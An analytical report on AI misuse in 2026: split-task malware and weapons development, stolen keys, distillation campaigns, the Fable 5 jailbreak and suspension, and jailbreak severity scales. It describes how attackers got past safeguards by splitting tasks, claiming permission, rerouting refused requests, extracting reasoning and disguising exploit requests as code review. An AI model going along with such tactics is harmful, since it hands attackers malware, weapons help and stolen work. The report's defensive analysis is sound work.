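Anthropic has now published technical indicators for several of the cases, and Microsoft has issued its own report on a method that one suspected Russian group used to reach hotel guests through compromised wi-fi. Outsiders can therefore check more than they could in 2025.

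An Iranian case supports the experiments on split tasks. The actor developed surveillance malware through free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks spread over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic does not say what share of the split requests succeeded, so the case can't be compared numerically with the simulations.

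A cell in northern Yemen used the same approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It divided the work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

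In some campaigns, the harm would be hard to detect even with access to every conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played fictional people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, in about 2.4 million messages. Each exchange looked like an ordinary role-play or companion service. The deception was in the advertising, which promised human partners, and the studio made money by charging users for messages. A stateful monitor could have detected that thousands of personas had similar instructions, but an honest role-play service would show the same pattern.

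A French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended with that of their owners. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. A monitor that stores its records by user ID would have filed the evidence under innocent customers, mixed with their normal work. Banning those customers would punish the victims of the theft, so the provider has to cancel the stolen keys and warn their owners.

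### Refused requests and other models

An attacker who meets a refusal can take the request elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers.

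OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user returned with documents describing it. Otherwise, its records would have indicated that the safeguard had worked. Much of the evidence is the user's own description, which may be exaggerated, although OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics.

Anthropic found a more systematic version in May 2026, after its biology classifier blocked a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer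 had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. The platform then began sending sensitive biology requests straight to more permissive models, and its developer's tests failed if any such request reached Claude. This made the platform harder for Anthropic to detect, because blocked requests had exposed it before. A fall in refusals can mean that attackers have given up or that they have learned which requests not to send.

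Attackers can also move to a weaker model from the same company. A researcher working on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited and mostly clerical help. The classifiers therefore reduced the benefit to the researcher without ending the project, and they will reduce it less in future if the least guarded models improve.

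The security group Cisco Talos provided a partial outside check by collecting logs from attackers' own computers, where coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor record what users type. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that safeguards offered little protection on any of the platforms. Most attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker who was refused switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected only after an operator of denial-of-service attacks had built the tools.

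Anthropic's nine refusals out of ten in the Iranian case covered requests that were malicious on their face, while Biasini describes whether attackers ended up with what they wanted. The two findings therefore measure different things, although Biasini's looks worse. The logs are also a skewed sample, since they come from people careless enough to expose them, and careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Judging by the logs, many attackers seem to need only a single account and a plausible excuse, without any coordination. Skill still mattered a great deal, as novices got crude tools that they could hardly improve, while experts got sophisticated ones.

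### Illicit distillation

AI companies routinely train smaller models on the answers of their own larger ones, a practice called distillation. It is illicit when a company uses answers from a competitor's model without the competitor's permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

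By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It notes that other American providers also face distillation attacks. OpenAI has drawn attention to them since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on them in 2026. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the five companies whose traffic it counted.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
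|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two companies got their material less directly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic believes the reseller's purpose was to record customers' exchanges.

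The July figure is about eighty times the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Part of the increase probably reflects better detection by Anthropic, and the July count also seems to include a kind of traffic that it had not described before.

Limits on each account are not enough, because some campaigns send only a few exchanges a day through each one. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account handled up to about 860. Zhipu's ten-day operation put 770,609 exchanges through its main pipeline, or roughly 280 per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. Moonshot's ten-day operation relayed almost 300,000 requests, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have hampered the first two operations but not the others, whose accounts used Claude less than many ordinary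 customers do.

### Resellers and the traffic they mix

The companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access in places where Anthropic does not sell it. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

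The same thing happened with whole groups of accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared payment details or network addresses can therefore lead an investigator to the reseller without revealing which of its customers is training a model. Banning the whole network also cuts off its other customers, some of whom may only want to use Claude.

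The February campaigns showed the expected signs of harvesting. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The prompts concentrated on a few subjects that are valuable for training, such as programming and tool use, and hundreds of accounts together sent tens of thousands of variations on one request.

Anthropic compared network addresses and details attached to the requests to work out who was behind the accounts. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also checked MiniMax's activity against its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly.

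By summer, harvesting was harder to detect from the prompts alone. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. These requests came from people doing real work, including an engineer whose code contained live passwords. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models but later replayed their conversations through Claude. Those conversations included personal and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. A detector designed to find one template in one language would miss most of this traffic, so the provider has to rely on payment and network records, or on any instructions the harvester adds. Alibaba, for instance, added the same text to every request in one of its pipelines.

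Many of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its answer, because it is especially useful for training. Anthropic withholds the raw version. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract it. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones to collect reasoning in a larger campaign.

Another company had Claude translate its earlier reasoning into various languages. Tests of multilingual safeguards mostly change the language of the request, but this attack varied the language of the answer.

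### Countermeasures against harvesting

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can remove the accounts together. The theory of repeated attempts supports this, as long as the investigation doesn't take too long. Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and it may require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use in an unsupported country. It tightened the checks on its programmes for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited these most often.

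Other measures make the answers less valuable to a harvester. Claude gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, new API accounts can't alter the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, which blocks a common extraction technique. Unlike bans, these measures also affect accounts that the provider has never linked to a campaign. They don't prevent training on the final answers, though, and some honest developers will miss being able to edit a conversation or read the full reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for how much each measure reduced harvesting or how many legitimate customers it affected.

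One case suggests that stronger safeguards on one model can push people who harvest its answers towards other models. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these accounts because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. This doesn't make its attributions wrong, but they are based on records that Anthropic describes without publishing.

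### Sharing between providers

Some attributions in the February distillation cases drew on information from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also notified the companies whose models had handled images and suggested replies in the dating-app scheme, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the biology platform.

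Sometimes a provider sees evidence of an attack on a competitor. Zhipu used Claude mainly to grade the cybersecurity answers it was collecting from the other American company's model, so Anthropic could see part of the campaign. Outside investigators can also alert providers to misuse. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led to the investigation of an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

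Network addresses and domains are the easiest things to share because they reveal little about customers' work, but attackers can replace them. The biology platform's operator returned within days. To join the pieces of a split task, companies would have to compare what their users asked, which raises privacy problems. They could exchange fingerprints of repeated text instead, but these would match only if the attacker reused the text. Companies may also have no record of what users asked. The biology platform sent traffic through a service that kept no conversation data, so Anthropic lacked the content of many of its requests.

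Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly links a customer to a campaign and others act on the warning, the customer could lose access to several services at once, and no single company could correct the error. A shared warning is therefore safer as a reason to investigate an account than as a reason to ban it.

### The missing denominators

The providers' reports cover only cases the provider detected and chose to publish, so readers can't calculate recall or a false-positive rate from them. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

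The report's biology chapter comes closest to providing a denominator. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. The count covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, which had good reason to hide.

The same gap makes it hard to tell why, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse that Anthropic reports involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Their safeguards may have driven attackers away, as they did with Zhipu. Investigators may also have failed to recognise the attackers who stayed.

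Logs from attackers' computers offer a way to measure a provider's recall, the share of campaigns it detects. Suppose Cisco Talos had logs from 50 campaigns on one provider's models, and the provider had already detected 30 of them. Its recall for campaigns of that kind would be about 60%. Careless attackers are probably easier for both organisations to find, so recall across all campaigns would be lower. The 60% would be an upper estimate, but it would measure detection of real attacks, which providers' own case reports cannot do.

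## The bypass of Claude Fable 5 and its suspension in June 2026

After learning of a reported jailbreak, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide for nearly three weeks. Outsiders found the gap in the model's safeguards and a government decided how to respond, whereas in the campaigns that providers investigated themselves, the provider decided how serious the misuse was and what to do about it.

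| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| By June 12 | Outsiders claim jailbreaks in public, and the government learns of a report by Amazon researchers |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
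| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

### The safeguards at launch

The two models differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. OpenAI later divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, but by account tier under a single model name.

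When Fable's classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Achin Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, puts the fallback rate at launch at under 5%, a figure that also covers biology and attempts to copy the model. Even a 1% rate would be twenty times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers had flagged on an earlier model, though the comparison is loose because the classifiers cover different subjects.

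After the suspension, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that the classifiers should and shouldn't block. Work is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders do it.

| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
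| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10 for danger, with ambiguous requests starting at 5 and clearly harmful ones at 8. Without a margin, it would block everything from 5 upwards, and a disguise that lowers the score by two points could get an ambiguous request through by turning a 6 into a 4. With a margin that lowers the blocking threshold to 2, the same disguise would fail. But the classifier would also block honest users' requests that score between 2 and 5, most of which are harmless.

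On the same scale, a minor jailbreak might make a request that deserves a 3 look like a 1. The request gets through, but it was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak makes only one kind of request that deserves a 9 look like a 1, while a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful requests. The margin therefore stops weak disguises but gives little protection against one that completely hides what is being requested.

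Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this has "real costs" with customers but allows the company to research jailbreaks and limit their effects. Monitors with a memory need these records to compare new requests with earlier sessions. Thirty days would have covered the ten-day investigation of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But if an attacker spread a campaign evenly over three months, the provider would hold only about a third of the record at any time, unless it kept flagged sessions for longer. Longer storage also increases the risk that confidential data, such as a customer's source code, will leak.

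### Probing by many outside parties

Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that none found a universal jailbreak. This was notable because the UK institute had found one in every system covered by its published trends report.

People publicly claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards within days of the launch. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* covers the best-known claim, made by a jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. He claimed to have used several AI agents to get prohibited material on cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that his examples did not show a real bypass of its core safeguards, and the public evidence remains disputed. Pliny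 also claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, which Anthropic does not treat as a safeguard failure because it publishes those prompts.

The Amazon researchers' report had far greater consequences. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws, which an honest developer would also ask it to do.

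These attempts don't amount to a coordinated campaign. There is no public evidence that Amazon's researchers and Pliny shared an aim or used each other's results, and Amazon later helped Anthropic review the report. If Pliny ran several agents together, that would be a small campaign in itself, but whether Pliny did so is disputed.

The incident suggests that a model's release brings in people who notice things that invited testers miss or pass over. The testers before launch may have seen the behaviour that Amazon reported and thought it unimportant, because they were looking for universal jailbreaks. But one incident can't show how often this happens, and nobody has counted the people who attacked Fable 5 in its first three days and found nothing.

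In late July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes running the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest, one of which was Fable 5. However, a standard collection of attacks may not include a request that looks like ordinary code repair, so a model can do very well on such a test and still have the kind of gap that Amazon found.

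### The directive and the government's reasons

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The shutdown exposed a limit of identity checks, which can confirm that a customer is a security professional without establishing the citizenship of each person who uses the account. A provider can follow an order about particular people only if it has already collected the relevant facts about them. Vetted access did help restore service, because the government could approve Mythos 5 for specific US organisations four days before it lifted the controls for everyone else.

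Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had by then received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the directive also relies on Anthropic's statement to describe the concern. Willison pointed readers to an Axios article on the talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, but noted that much of it came from unnamed sources close to one side or the other. When the department approved the partial return of Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

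There is a plausible case for the directive. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* presents the government's concern as straightforward: if people can jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive cyber capabilities, an enemy may obtain them. Mythos 5 was also the model underlying Fable 5. An official who saw one successful bypass could reasonably have worried less about the few flaws in the demonstration than about what the same technique might produce on more valuable software. Finding that out would take time, and the model was already on sale.

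Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published that month by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, which concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's argument against a standard of zero jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining ones are to find, which a regulator would want to know. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence.

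### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic published no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts for these tests. It also does not say whether it pointed the weaker models to the right part of the code or had them find the flaws in a large program without help, which is harder. The tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe how widely it tried the technique on harder targets.

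Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. On June 12 it wrote of a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It first mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 post, which classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. Yet the list it published in early July puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use, well beyond the safety margin. These classifications can be consistent, because Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak includes some that reach ambiguous requests, and every model it tested could do what was demonstrated. But the label "minor" then depends more on what other models can do than on the kind of help Fable gave.

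The closest thing to an outside assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and it concerns the safeguards in general, which can be very strong overall and still have one serious gap. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. According to Resilient Cyber, the security specialist Katie Moussouris has discussed on a podcast her review of parts of the Amazon report.

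The organisations that examined the evidence most closely all had some stake in the outcome. Anthropic wanted the suspension lifted, Amazon had written the report and was Anthropic's partner in Glasswing, and CAISI was part of the government that had imposed the controls. This doesn't show that they were wrong, but outsiders can't check how severe the bypass was without Amazon's report.

### The repair and its cost

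Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. An attacker can keep trying, so it matters how useful those answers are. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI. The figure also covers only that specific technique, not variants of it.

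The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign, so these flags are errors by its own standard. Such errors are almost inevitable given the nature of the bypass, because a classifier that has to stop requests disguised as code repair will also stop some sincere ones. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its writer ran into Fable's classifiers while searching for recent literature on jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 took over the conversation.

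The fallback softens the effect on honest users, who still get an answer. But an attacker who tries Amazon's technique now reaches Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. The repair therefore changes little about what people can get with the technique, except that it prevents them from reaching abilities that only Fable has.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share threat reports with it before publication. Quartz (2026) notes that the early access applies to models that materially advance capabilities. Early access might not have prevented this dispute, because the US government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

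### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic proposed such a method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
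- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it, for example when a jailbreak produced a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow and unreliable. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

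Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging component. Suppose a jailbroken model finds this flaw. In December 2021, with no other tool able to find it, the capability gain is large, because the attacker gets a way into a great many unpatched systems. The assessor then scores the other three points, and the jailbreak gets a serious rating. If the model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public, easy to use and effective on many other known flaws.

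A rating on this scale therefore needs a date, because it can fall when a competitor releases a better model, even if nobody has repaired the safeguard. That makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, since an attacker will use whatever tool is easiest to get. But it also means that a company with weak safeguards lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company while increasing the total danger.

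Based on Anthropic's own test results, the flaws Amazon reported would probably rate CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and made its main defence in that dispute the first step of the calculation. The criterion is still sensible, but its origin is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to apply it.

An earlier score shows that the choice of criteria matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique from 0 to 10 using

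10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

where BV is the share of tested vendors whose models it works on and BM is the share of tested models. The other two terms reflect how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that gets every tested model to repeat a textbook database attack would score at least 4, because BV and BM are both 1. The CJS scale would give it zero. 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers can already do, so it is better suited to showing how widely a weakness is shared than how much harm it adds.

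Resilient Cyber points to two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws and the model for Anthropic's proposal. For years the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. It has since replaced those rules with a method that takes the circumstances into account. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same score as the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems, though the second could do far more damage.

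### Uptake since July

Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft in late November 2026. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released its own framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar, though the publication could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework.

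| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity, July 2026 | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
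| Baseline | Tools available at the time of the assessment | Existing models and tools, so it moves as they improve |

The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3. For capability gain, a 3 means that the jailbroken model can do about as much in a cyberattack as it could without safeguards. For scope, a 3 requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A 0 means that a company's ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to deal with the finding, not that the company should ignore it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

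The Forum's involvement extends the method to more companies, but the companies that make the models still write the rules for judging them. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that such a framework would face the same doubts as software vendors that score their own flaws. It proposed moving the work to a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, a software security nonprofit whose own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities had reached version 0.8. The article's author is a founding member of that scoring project, which also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, US government agencies, banks and universities.
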